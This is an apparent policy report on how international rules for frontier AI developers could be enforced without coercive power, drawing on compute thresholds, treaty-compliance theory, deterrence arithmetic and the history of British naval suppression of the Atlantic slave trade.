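# Enforcing International Rules on Frontier AI Developers Without Coercive Power

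## What it means to enforce a rule on an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. Examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, names the United States and China as the main countries in the field. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many international rules for these developers, ranging from outside audits to a halt in training, out of concern that people will misuse the models or lose control of them. All of these rules would be hard to enforce, because there is no world police force and hardly any government could shut down a data centre in another country, or would try. Researchers in international law and economics have long studied whether rules can hold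 without that power, mostly in work on tariffs, missiles and pollution.

### Compute, FLOP and model weights

Most of the proposals regulate developers through compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs. Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts a model in a stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that most rely on thresholds, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Any threshold would need regular revision because better algorithms keep reducing the compute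 that a given model needs.

The size of a data centre is easier to express in H100-equivalents, each of which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so 10,000 of them working at that rate would reach the EU's threshold in about twelve days. Real training runs stay well below the peak, so they would take perhaps a month.

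Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are stored in a file, which anyone who holds it can copy. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, so drafters prefer to base rules on compute. Scholefield and colleagues repeat an earlier paper's description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

### From a treaty to a company

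A treaty between governments does not bind OpenAI. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains that a treaty is an agreement between states, and that international law binds a state only with its consent. The company is bound only when the state with jurisdiction over it (because its headquarters, staff or data centres are there) turns the treaty into domestic law. That state can use its courts and police to compel the company to obey. The other parties to the treaty have no courts or police on that state's territory, so they have to hold its government to its promise and rely on it to enforce the law against the company. A state that never joined the treaty, a non-party, owes the others nothing under it.

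It can be hard to tell a company's breach from its government's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among its open problems how outsiders would know whether a government had backed a company's violation, and whether to blame the cloud provider that owns the chips or the customer who rents them. It suggests relying on reporting duties, since a host government should notice a violation on its own territory sooner than an international inspector would. This assumes that the government wants to notice violations, but if the developer is a state project, the government would have to report itself.

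A state can also deal with a foreign developer directly, without going through its home government, if it controls something the developer needs, such as access to customers or chips. The state can then attach conditions to that access.

### Verification, enforcement and coercion

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping a rule. Enforcement is what others do to make a party comply or to respond when it doesn't. Most work on AI agreements has focused on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools that give one party more confidence in another's compliance, typically by detecting violations, and treats the response to a violation as a separate component of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that penalise violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking,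 but analyse only the last of these. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds few concrete proposals for enforcement, so it uses severe economic sanctions, a measure from other fields, as a baseline.

Arms control has long had the same gap between detecting violations and responding to them. Fred Iklé raised the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) applies his question to the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the 1920s. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each against a limit of 33,000. By the account that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, which better inspectors would have helped with, but domestic politics also kept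 it from responding to the ones it knew about or suspected.

*The Closing Window* says that any AI restraint requires states to believe both that others will detect a violation and that consequences will follow. Leaders might be reluctant to impose those consequences, but the paper argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to act against another state's. This is plausible when an agreement is signed, but less so several years later, when elections may have brought in different leaders.

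The available responses range from violent to very mild. Force is the most direct, and British warships used it against slave ships in the nineteenth century. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that states might need it in extreme cases to disrupt AI development. States more commonly use legal compulsion, ordering an activity to stop and sending officers if the order has no effect, but they can do this only within their jurisdiction.

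Exclusion leaves the rule-breaker free to carry on, but without the trade, finance, technology or membership that others had been providing. Reciprocal withdrawal is narrower: when one party breaks the agreement, the others stop keeping their side of it. This is an obvious response in a tariff agreement but an odd one for AI, because answering a secret training run with one's own gives up the restraint that the agreement was for. Gan's model of a pause in AI development still relies on it, since a government that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme.

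Payment and technical help are for parties that lack the money or staff to comply. The threat of withholding them can also be used for enforcement, and Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts withholding a promised loan or technology transfer as a penalty. Damage to reputation is the mildest response, and nobody has to organise it. A state that breaks its word may find it harder to get the next agreement.

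An international inspectorate would probably escalate through several of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a sequence in which the inspecting body first asks for clarification, then investigates, then demands more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of a computing cluster, and may finally impose partial penalties. The body could demand the pause, but switching the cluster off would require the host state or force.

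Writers disagree about which of these responses to call coercive. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) treats exclusion as a nonviolent form of coercion, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes the aim of blunt trade restrictions as "to coerce". This report uses the word more narrowly. Coercive capability is the power to stop, seize or shut down an activity without the consent of whoever runs it, by force or by legal compulsion. A trade ban can ruin a company without being coercive in this sense, because the company may choose to bear the loss and keep training. The narrow meaning is useful because a body that cannot shut a developer down may still be able to do it serious harm.

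### Management or punishment

Chayes and Chayes doubt that punishment explains much of why states comply with treaties. They argue that states usually comply because they negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and because officials follow established rules out of habit and to save effort. When a state doesn't comply, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the social and economic changes the treaty calls for take time. They consider sanctions costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, and think clearer rules, help with implementation, and talks over disputed cases do more to improve compliance. This view became known as the managerial school.

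One of Chayes and Chayes's examples supports their argument less well than the rest. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences let the Soviet Union build certain radars only on the edge of its territory. It built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. It then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border, which Chayes and Chayes accept was a real violation. They report that some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged it. It can take years to tell whether a state is relying on an ambiguous text or deliberately testing the other side.

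Downs and colleagues accept the finding that states mostly comply with treaties, but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They compare that inference to one made by a school board member who finds as few mistakes at orchestra concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals as in one that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The under-rehearsed orchestras may have chosen easier pieces, and states likewise choose their treaties. A fair comparison has to hold constant the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A good record on shallow treaties is little evidence of how well states would comply with deep ones.

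They back this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. A 5 percent cut holds if each side would respond to a violation by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and with their chosen numbers, even threatening to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut above 37.19 percent.

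The data they and others have gathered fit this picture but don't settle the matter. Downs reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth of cooperation and extent of enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. Demanding treaties therefore do tend to come with penalties, but the correlation doesn't show whether the penalties produce the compliance. The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 percent were deep, yet had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede this, but reply that the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the baseline was by then disappearing. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, the law professors Scott and Stephan offer the managerial side some support. They point to some evidence from studies of private contracts that outside coercion crowds out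 the parties' own readiness to keep a bargain, and explore whether the same could happen between states.

Rules on frontier developers could fall almost anywhere on this scale. A duty to publish an existing safety policy is easy to enforce, while a cap on training in the middle of a race is very hard. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that enforcement of such a cap would need to be very strong and perhaps respond to quite small deviations. The managerial remedies would still be useful there, because penalties can't settle disagreements about what a rule covers. Scholefield and colleagues note that specialists already disagree over whether a FLOP threshold should count only the main training run or also the later tuning and use of the model.

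### Who carries out the punishment

Hathaway and Shapiro think people underrate international law because it has no police. They call exclusion "outcasting", which means denying those who disobey "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". Medieval Iceland enforced its law this way, and so do the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Universal Postal Union. Often an international body rules on the violation and member states exclude the violator.

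Outcasting needs no violence when the excluders can withdraw the benefit themselves, as when a country stops trading. It is weaker when it means forbidding something. Under the main convention on pollution from ships, a port state must keep a substandard tanker from sailing, but if the crew starts the engines anyway, somebody has to stop the ship. The same distinction applies to AI. A state can refuse to sell chips to a developer without the developer's consent, but an order to stop training on chips the developer already owns works only if the developer obeys or the police enforce it.

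Hathaway and Shapiro set out other limits of the method. It does nothing about violations that nobody detects. It also requires some existing cooperation to withdraw, and when they wrote, Myanmar was already so isolated that outsiders had little left to take away. Finally, it favours powerful countries. After Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, the arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, but Antigua had not done so. It relied on the United States for 58.2 percent of its imports and, in effect, for its defence. This last limit probably matters most for AI, because the countries that host the leading AI developers are also ones that others would suffer most from cutting off.

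If an exclusion also hurts the excluder, it is unclear who would carry it out. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, assumes that no third party can enforce such agreements. They must therefore be self-enforcing, which means that each party must find it in its own interest to join, to comply, and to punish others that do not comply. In Barrett's models, such agreements achieve little when many countries take part.

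Barrett later argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that both sides of the compliance dispute had neglected participation. A state can leave a treaty by giving notice, so a penalty that falls only on members gives a state that wants to cheat a reason to leave. The largest violation the other members need to deter is a member acting as it would outside the treaty. If they can credibly threaten a penalty big enough to make staying outside unattractive, they need no further penalty to deter cheating. But larger penalties usually do more harm to the states that impose them, and threats to use them are less credible.

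Two cases in Barrett's 2008 paper show what makes a penalty credible. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The ruling entitled the European Union to impose tariffs in return, and its list of targets included citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also had a penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could first hold out for a looser limit or just miss the target again.

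### The arithmetic of deterrence

A government tempted to cheat compares what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. The threat of a penalty deters it when

p × F > G

where G is the gain from cheating, F the size of the penalty, and p the chance that the others both catch the cheat and impose the penalty. The penalty has to be measured against the cheat's gain, whatever the victim's loss. Downs gives the case of a pollution rule: a violation that saves a state $20 million takes a larger penalty to deter than one that saves it $2 million.

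In an invented example, a government that has joined an agreement capping training runs considers letting a national developer secretly exceed the cap. The run would be worth $2 billion to the country. The other parties have a 40 percent chance of noticing and, if they notice, a 75 percent chance of carrying out their response, a trade cut-off that would cost the country $5 billion. The chance of punishment, p, is then 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.3, and the expected loss is $1.5 billion, so cheating pays. The other parties could make the expected loss exceed the gain by raising the penalty above $6.7 billion or their chance of noticing above 53 percent. Responding to every violation they noticed would only make the two equal.

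Mistakes in monitoring also affect whether governments join. Suppose the others have a 5 percent chance of penalising a government that has done nothing wrong. An honest member then expects to lose 0.05 × F by belonging. The penalty deters only to the extent that breaking the rule makes it more likely, so the condition tightens to (0.30 − 0.05) × F > $2 billion, and the penalty has to exceed $8 billion. Suppose too that membership is worth $0.4 billion to an honest government, after the costs of complying but before any mistaken penalty.

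| Penalty | Chance of penalty for a cheat | Extra expected loss from cheating | Cheating pays? | Honest member's expected loss | Honest government joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 30% | $1.25 billion | Yes | $0.25 billion | Yes |
| $9 billion | 30% | $2.25 billion | No | $0.45 billion | No |
| $5 billion | 50% | $2.25 billion | No | $0.25 billion | Yes |

The $9 billion penalty stops the cheating but drives honest governments away. Raising the chance of detection from 40 to about 67 percent stops the cheating just as well without driving them away, provided the closer monitoring does not lead to more false accusations.

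Governments can protect themselves from a heavy penalty by staying out of an agreement or by weakening its terms. Barrett (2008) warns that adding penalties may lead the parties to weaken the terms so that nobody is ever penalized. In an AI agreement, a higher compute threshold would have this effect. Theoretical results are mixed, though. In a model of environmental agreements with costly enforcement, the resource economist McEvoy finds that fewer agreements are worth making, but those that form attract more members.

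Detecting violations also takes resources, and that cost can keep states from joining, just as a penalty can. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause only while each gains at least as much from it as it must spend on monitoring the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. With Gan's illustrative figures, the pause can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes a pause impossible from the start. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring. It leaves out Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

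## British patrols, treaties and courts against the slave trade, 1807–1845

Deterrence can also fail when the enforcer has military force. In the early nineteenth century, Britain had the world's strongest navy and wanted to end the Atlantic slave trade, in which merchants from several countries shipped captive Africans to the Americas. British warships could overpower almost any slave ship they caught, but they often had no legal right to stop it. Slave traders planned their voyages around these gaps in the law.

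### The need for a treaty

From 1 May 1807, Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade. British ships had carried 52 percent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, according to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999). The navy could enforce the ban on British ships without any other country's consent, and the trade under the British flag soon shrank. But if other countries kept the trade legal, the ban would only move it to other flags, as *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008) explains. British sugar planters, who had been the ban's strongest opponents, now wanted the navy to act against foreign slave traders, because their competitors could still buy new slaves and they could not.

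While Britain was at war with Napoleon's France, the law of nations allowed it to search merchant ships on the high seas, including neutral ones that might be helping the enemy. British naval captains also used these searches to seize slave ships. In 1808 one captain captured the *Amedie*, an American ship carrying 105 captives to Cuba. The appeal court in London conceded that Britain could not make laws for other countries. But it presumed the slave trade unlawful unless the owner could prove that his own country permitted it, and the United States had banned it. From 1810 to 1816, British courts tried between 9 and 20 percent of each year's known slaving voyages.

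Peace ended Britain's wartime power to search ships. By then the government was under heavy pressure at home, where in 1814 more than 750,000 people, in a country of about 12 million, signed petitions against a peace treaty that let France continue the slave trade for five years. The foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, privately thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations, so Britain offered them incentives to agree to it. It offered France cash or a West Indian island, and Spain a loan of 10 million dollars, but both refused. At the Congress of Vienna in February 1815, the European powers declared the trade repugnant to humanity but left each country to decide when to end it.

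British ships kept seizing foreign slavers for a while anyway, and one seizure led to the main judgment on such seizures, the High Court of Admiralty's *Le Louis* (1817). In March 1816 the cutter *Queen Charlotte* captured a French brig off West Africa. According to the case report, the Crown alleged that the brig's crew had bargained for twelve slaves and had killed eight of the cutter's men while resisting the search. A British court in Sierra Leone condemned the brig, which meant the owner forfeited it.

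Sir William Scott reversed that decision on 15 December 1817. He held that in peacetime a warship could search a foreign merchant ship only on suspicion of piracy or with a treaty's permission. Slave trading was not piracy under the law of nations. France had agreed by treaty to ban the trade, but not to let British officers board French ships. In a passage quoted in *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), Scott argued that no government could liberate Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states".

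After this ruling, a country's promise to ban the trade gave others no authority to check whether its ships were obeying. Checking required a right of search, meaning legal authority for a warship to stop and inspect another country's merchant ships in peacetime, and only that other country could grant it. The British government had already chosen to rely on treaties. It admitted in July 1816 that peacetime searches were illegal, and it signed treaties with Portugal and Spain a few months before Scott ruled. The European research project Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies credits the judgment with helping to put British policy on a firmer footing of detailed treaties.

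### From search to judgment

Britain paid for the first rights of search. It promised Spain £400,000 and Portugal £300,000, and forgave the rest of a £600,000 loan to Portugal. Under the treaties of 1817, each side's navy could search the other's merchant ships. The Netherlands signed a similar treaty in 1818, and Brazil agreed to one in 1826 in exchange for British recognition of its independence. Spain's ban on the slave trade covered all latitudes from 1820, but Portugal's applied only north of the equator, and most of Portugal's trade went to Brazil, in the south.

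To search a ship, a warship had to carry special instructions issued under the treaty, and its captain needed reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship held slaves. Only an officer of at least lieutenant's rank could conduct the search (*International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*). If he found captives and the ship fell under one of the treaties, a small prize crew sailed it to the nearest court with jurisdiction. The captives often stayed on board until the trial was over, and some nearly always died. Between two and 31 people had died on each of the ten ships that captors brought before the British-Portuguese court at Sierra Leone in the second half of 1838.

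The court was a mixed commission, with one judge from Britain and one from the other country. The captor handed over the ship's papers and a sworn account of the capture, and a registrar asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of questions. The judges were supposed to decide within twenty days, and nobody could appeal. If they disagreed, they drew lots between two arbitrators, one from each country, and the one chosen cast the deciding vote.

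The two judges on the British-Brazilian court at Sierra Leone disagreed in ten cases. Each time, the arbitrator, who was chosen by lot, sided with the judge from his own country, so the lottery in effect decided the outcome. But a Brazilian judge took part in only 28 of the court's 109 cases, and British judges decided the other 81 alone. Tropical disease killed many officials, and Britain replaced its own promptly while other governments often left their seats empty.

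When a commission condemned a ship, officials sold it at auction and the two governments split the proceeds. Much of the money generally went to the captors as prize money, and one commander earned £2,628 from it between 1839 and 1843. The freed captives received certificates of freedom. The slave ship's crew usually escaped punishment because the commissions could not try them for crimes. The commissioners at Sierra Leone complained that these sailors went on to man other slavers. Buyers put some of the auctioned ships back into the slave trade, so in later years officials broke up some condemned ships and sold the pieces.

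A captor who seized a ship by mistake was personally liable for damages, although his government underwrote them, and the court could return the captives to the people who claimed to own them. A British warship captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than 400 captives aboard and sent it to Rio de Janeiro, where the court refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian. The prize crew sailed it back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone. British judges there, sitting alone, released it in 1834 because it had been captured south of the equator. They wrote to London that they were distressed to watch it leave for the Americas again with the captives on board.

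Such releases were uncommon. By Martinez's count, the commissions condemned 567 ships and released 56. At Sierra Leone, where the colonial government supported the courts, they condemned 484 and released 29, but at Rio they released 14 of 39.

### Seizing empty ships

At first the treaties allowed a seizure only if there were slaves on board. Amendments with Spain and Portugal in 1822 and 1823 extended this to ships that had carried slaves earlier in the same voyage. But a slaver could still wait off the African coast with shackles in its hold, and British officers could not seize it until it had loaded its captives.

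Equipment clauses closed this gap by allowing officers to seize ships that were fitted out for slaving but had no slaves aboard. The evidence might be manacles, planks for a slave deck, or far more food and water than the crew needed. The Netherlands accepted such a clause readily, but few slavers used its flag. Spain agreed only in 1835, eighteen years after its first treaty. Portugal agreed in 1842, after the British Parliament had authorised the navy in 1839 to seize Portuguese slavers without Portugal's consent. Brazil never ratified an equipment clause, but from 1839 British judges read one into the existing Brazilian treaty over the objections of their Brazilian colleagues, who in Martinez's view probably had the better legal argument.

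The commissions condemned at least 225 empty ships, about two-fifths of all the ships they condemned. At the period's average of about 400 captives per ship, the empty ships would have carried some 90,000 people, though traders probably shipped many of them on other vessels instead. After 1835 traders used the Spanish flag noticeably less and the flag of Portugal, which had no equipment clause yet, much more. The timing is consistent with Spain's new equipment clause causing the shift, but the clause may not explain all of it, because the trade as a whole was growing in those years.

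### Flags and non-parties

Because a ship's nationality determined who could search it, many slavers carried more than one flag and set of papers. A captain with French and Portuguese flags could show the Portuguese flag to a French warship and the French flag to a British one. The commissions responded by looking at where the owner lived and traded, and condemned some ships with Portuguese or American papers as Spanish. This helped only after an officer had boarded the ship, and he risked having to pay damages if he guessed its nationality wrongly.

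A system that covered every flag would have removed the problem. Russia proposed one in 1818, with a permanent international council, its own courts, and a naval force entitled to search the ships of all countries. Britain, which had already failed to persuade France to accept mixed commissions, doubted that anyone could set up such a complicated body or keep it running. It kept negotiating with one country at a time.

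France never joined the commissions. In 1831 it agreed to mutual searches, on condition that each country's courts tried its own ships, and slavers largely stopped using the French flag. French public anger at the British searches broke out in 1841, and Kaufmann and Pape report that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. France promised instead to station its own warships off the African coast, and few slavers went back to using the French flag.

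The United States held out longer. Congress had declared slave trading piracy, punishable by death, in 1820, but President Monroe considered mixed courts unconstitutional. An 1824 treaty would have allowed mutual searches and left trials to each country's own courts. It failed when the Senate attached conditions that Britain would not accept. For many years American law also did not cover empty slave ships. A slaver could therefore sail to Africa under the American flag, which kept the British away, and switch to another flag once it had loaded captives, to avoid seizure by American warships.

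In 1840 British and American commanders off West Africa went around their governments by agreeing to hand over slave ships that only the other could lawfully hold. Washington disavowed the arrangement in 1841, during a dispute over searches that caused a war scare. That December London ordered its officers not to capture or even visit American ships, "whether they shall have slaves on board or not". They could still board a ship if they suspected that its American flag was false. In 1842 the two countries signed a treaty under which the United States kept its own squadron off Africa, but the treaty included no right of search.

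Writers differ on how much these refusals hurt the campaign. Wills (2012), in *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, writes that slave traders often used the American flag as cover. Martinez finds that neither the French nor the American flag covered a dominant share of the trade between 1830 and 1850, though her data may miss ships that flew the American flag only on the way to Africa. Traders under pressure more often turned to sailing without a flag. The British could board such a ship, but its crew may have been harder to prosecute at home.

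Contemporaries disagreed too. Lord Palmerston, for many years foreign secretary, told Parliament that the trade would practically disappear if Spain and Brazil kept their treaties, whatever the Americans did. Commodore Hotham, who had commanded the squadron off Africa, thought the American refusal more serious. Considerable evidence supports Palmerston's complaint about Spain and Brazil. Port officials in Havana cleared ships that were obviously equipped for slaving, and in 1836, more than fifteen years after Spain's ban took effect, a Havana newspaper advertised newly imported Africans for sale. The treaties let British officers search Spanish ships at sea but gave them no power over Spanish ports.

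### How much of the trade the navy caught

The squadron off West Africa had six ships in 1818 and 27 by 1848 to watch about 2,000 miles of coast. It had some help from British judges in Havana, who reported ships that had left for Africa equipped for slaving. The Foreign Office passed their reports on to Sierra Leone.

The mixed commissions heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people, about 65,000 of them in Sierra Leone. Officials in Cuba and Brazil forced many of the others into repeated "apprenticeships" that were close to slavery. Kaufmann and Pape put the slave trade at an average of 525,000 people per decade from 1811 to 1850, or 2.1 million in all, so the commissions freed the equivalent of about 4 percent.

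The naval historian Christopher Lloyd estimated that the British navy stopped only about 10 percent of the slave traffic, a figure that *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* repeats. The navy looks more successful by his other estimate, that it captured one slave ship in four.

| Source | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | 6.2% | People released by naval patrols, out of all those embarked in 1808–63 |
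| Lloyd | About 10% | Traffic stopped |
| Martinez | 18.8% | Known voyages that ended in a mixed commission, average for 1830–45 |
| Eltis | About 20% | Ships intercepted and condemned in any court |
| Lloyd | About 25% | Slave ships captured |
| Martinez | 39% | Known voyages that ended in a mixed commission, for departures in 1835, the peak year |

The lowest precise figure counts people, while the higher ones count ships. An empty slaver counts as a capture, but its seizure released nobody, and the traders could send another ship for the captives waiting ashore. The figures also depend on the years and courts they cover. The mixed commissions were busiest in the late 1830s and early 1840s, when about one known voyage in five or six came before them. They handled only 572 of the 1,635 slave ships that the historian David Eltis counted as condemned between 1808 and 1867. British and other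 national courts dealt with most of the rest.

Martinez warns that her percentages are probably too high. The database behind them draws partly on court records, so voyages that ended in court are more likely to appear in it than those that got through. The figures for ships are still the most useful for judging whether the navy deterred traders, because investors put money into ships and wanted to know how likely they were to return.

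### The break-even capture rate

Suppose that a slaving voyage which escapes capture returns the investors' stake plus a profit of r, and that a captured one loses the whole stake. If c is the chance of capture, the expected profit is (1 − c) × r and the expected loss is c. Slaving stops paying when

c > r / (1 + r)

This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, with the lost voyage as the penalty. If a successful voyage makes a 30 percent profit, the break-even capture rate is 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent. Out of 100 voyages with equal investments, the 77 that got through would make a total profit of about 23 times the investment in one voyage, and the 23 that were captured would lose the same amount.

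If successful voyages made a 30 percent profit, the navy came close to making the trade unprofitable. At the average capture rate of 18.8 percent for 1830–45, investors would still have made about 6 percent per voyage, and at Lloyd's rate of one in four they would have lost money. But the surviving accounts suggest that profits were much higher. *‘No commercial activity leaves greater benefit’* (Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla, 2023) reconstructed 17 expeditions organised in Havana between 1815 and 1830. The successful ones returned close to 100 percent in six to nine months. Two others sold their captives and still lost money, and including them lowers the average to 84 percent.

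| Voyages | Profit if not captured | Break-even capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 30% | 23% |
| Five Havana voyages, 1829–30 | 62% | 38% |
| All 17 Havana voyages, 1815–30 | 84% | 46% |
| The 15 profitable voyages among them | 100% | 50% |

Even at the profits of 1829–30, the capture rate reached the break-even point only in the peak year of 1835, and Martinez's figure for that year is probably an overestimate. In a typical year of the commissions' busiest period, the risk of capture was nearly one in five, so an investor who would double his money on a successful voyage could still expect a profit of about 62 percent. Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla also find that the risk on the Cuban route was high only at first and then fell steadily, which would have weakened deterrence there further.

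Seventeen sets of accounts are a small sample, and a few of their figures are extrapolations. The formula also treats profit as fixed, but the patrols affected it. They raised the traders' costs because insurers at times charged more, refused cover, or excluded seizures under the treaties from their policies. But slave prices in the Americas also rose considerably during the campaign. If the patrols contributed to that rise by making new captives scarcer, each ship that got through earned more, and stopping the trade required a higher capture rate.

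On some stretches of coast the navy did pass the break-even rate. Captain Edward Butterfield captured 40 vessels between 1840 and 1842. Portuguese merchants told him that he had taken at least three-fifths of the slavers trying to sail from his part of the coast, and at that rate a voyage would need a profit of 150 percent to be worth the risk. The captives on the last ship he took had spent fourteen months in holding pens because no slaver could get out. On a lawful merchant ship, he found slave traders going home to Rio with their families because the business was no longer profitable. He sent many of the ships he captured to a British court on St Helena, which had no foreign judge.

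## How the Atlantic slave trade ended, and what force contributed

By the late 1830s Britain had treaties with most of the countries whose flags the slavers used, but the slave trade was still growing. Brazil had banned it in 1831, as it had promised Britain, but the ban had so little effect that the trade boomed later in the decade. British ministers then began sending the navy against foreign slavers without the consent of the governments concerned, first Portugal's and later Brazil's. They never did this to France or the United States.

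### Seizures without consent, 1839–1844

Britain acted against Portugal first because much of the trade sailed under the Portuguese flag and Portugal still refused to let the British seize slave ships with no slaves aboard. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, authorised the navy to seize any ship under that flag that carried slaves or was equipped to carry them. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* explains that he soon saw a legal problem, because without a treaty permitting the seizure, a ship's owner could sue the officer who had made it. Palmerston therefore asked Parliament to protect the officers. The Act of 1839 did so, and it let them take Portuguese ships to British courts, which had no Portuguese judge.

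The House of Lords rejected the bill at first. The Duke of Wellington cited the *Le Louis* judgment of 1817, which required a treaty for peacetime searches, and warned that provoking other maritime nations risked "universal war". The bill eventually passed, no such war followed, and Portugal signed a treaty on British terms in 1842.

Some officers also attacked the trade on land. In 1840 Captain Denman blockaded the Gallinas, a notorious slaving station on the West African coast. He captured fifteen vessels, freed 800 captives, and destroyed the European dealers' stores and eight barracoons, the pens where dealers held captives until a ship arrived. Patrols at sea could not free captives waiting on shore. From mid-1839 to mid-1842, heavier pressure from the squadrons significantly reduced the trade to Brazil.

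British lawyers then stopped these methods. A Conservative government had taken office in 1841, with Lord Aberdeen as foreign secretary. In May 1842 its legal advisers withdrew their support for what Denman had done, and the navy told its officers not to destroy slaving stations unless the local ruler had formally agreed. Aberdeen wrote to the Admiralty that even an eminent good should not be pursued "otherwise than by lawful means". Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* records that one of his letters on the possible illegality of the raid became public by accident. A slave dealer named Buron sued Denman for damages. The court found for Denman in 1848, but the six-year case deterred other officers from similar raids. By July 1844 officers already had orders to make no captures in Brazilian or West African waters without the local authorities' agreement.

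### The Aberdeen Act of 1845

In 1845 Brazil declared that its 1826 treaty with Britain had lapsed and closed the mixed commission at Rio de Janeiro. This threatened the British navy's right to search Brazilian ships. Despite his scruples about Denman, Aberdeen found another legal basis for searches in the treaty's first article, in which Brazil had agreed that slave trading by its subjects would be "deemed and treated as piracy". The *Le Louis* ruling had allowed peacetime searches on suspicion of piracy, and any country could try a pirate in its own courts. Aberdeen's Act therefore authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slavers and take them before British judges.

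The legal argument was obviously flawed, because Brazil's legislature had never made slave trading piracy and its executive could not create a crime by signing a treaty. The British prime minister, Robert Peel, replied that Brazil did not need to pass a statute, since it had acknowledged the trade as piracy and any nation could punish pirates. Aberdeen had been confident that the government's lawyers would supply "such an opinion as we desire". They did, but after the Act passed they indicated that they doubted its validity.

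For several years the Act did not reduce the trade. Captures rose, but so did demand for slave-grown sugar. Traders bought faster ships, used slow old ones as decoys, and formed an association to spread their losses.

### Brazil gives way, 1850

Palmerston returned to the Foreign Office in 1846 and stepped up the campaign off Brazil in 1849. Warships that had been servicing a blockade of Buenos Aires could now move north. A well-placed local informant supplied regular, accurate reports on the slavers. By June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian harbours and landing men. At Paranaguá, a port in the south, a warship and a Brazilian fort fired on each other. Rumours spread that Palmerston would blockade the whole coast or declare war.

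On 8 July most members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies supported strong resistance to Britain. Three days later the Council of State, which advised the emperor, met under his chairmanship and decided against it. A long conflict would paralyse Brazil's commerce and cut public revenue, about half of which came from tariffs. It might also encourage slaves to revolt and undo the country's recent stability. Brazil expected a conflict with Argentina too, and did not want Britain against it as well. The foreign minister, Paulino, told the deputies that the traders had gained more from the trade than the planters, and that the planters would have to adapt. He said Brazil was isolated and asked whether it could "resist the torrent". No other state had supported Brazil, although its legal case against the British was good.

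By September Brazil had a new law against the slave trade. Brazil had greatly reduced the traffic by the end of the year and almost ended it by 1853.

The British threat was weaker than it appeared to the Brazilian government. The fight at Paranaguá had alarmed British naval officers, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* describes Britain's position from then on as partly a bluff. Keeping warships in Brazilian harbours depended on Palmerston's leadership, support in Parliament, and calm elsewhere in South America. If Brazil had held out, British political and legal support for the operation might well have collapsed, as it had after 1840.

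### Strong states and weak ones

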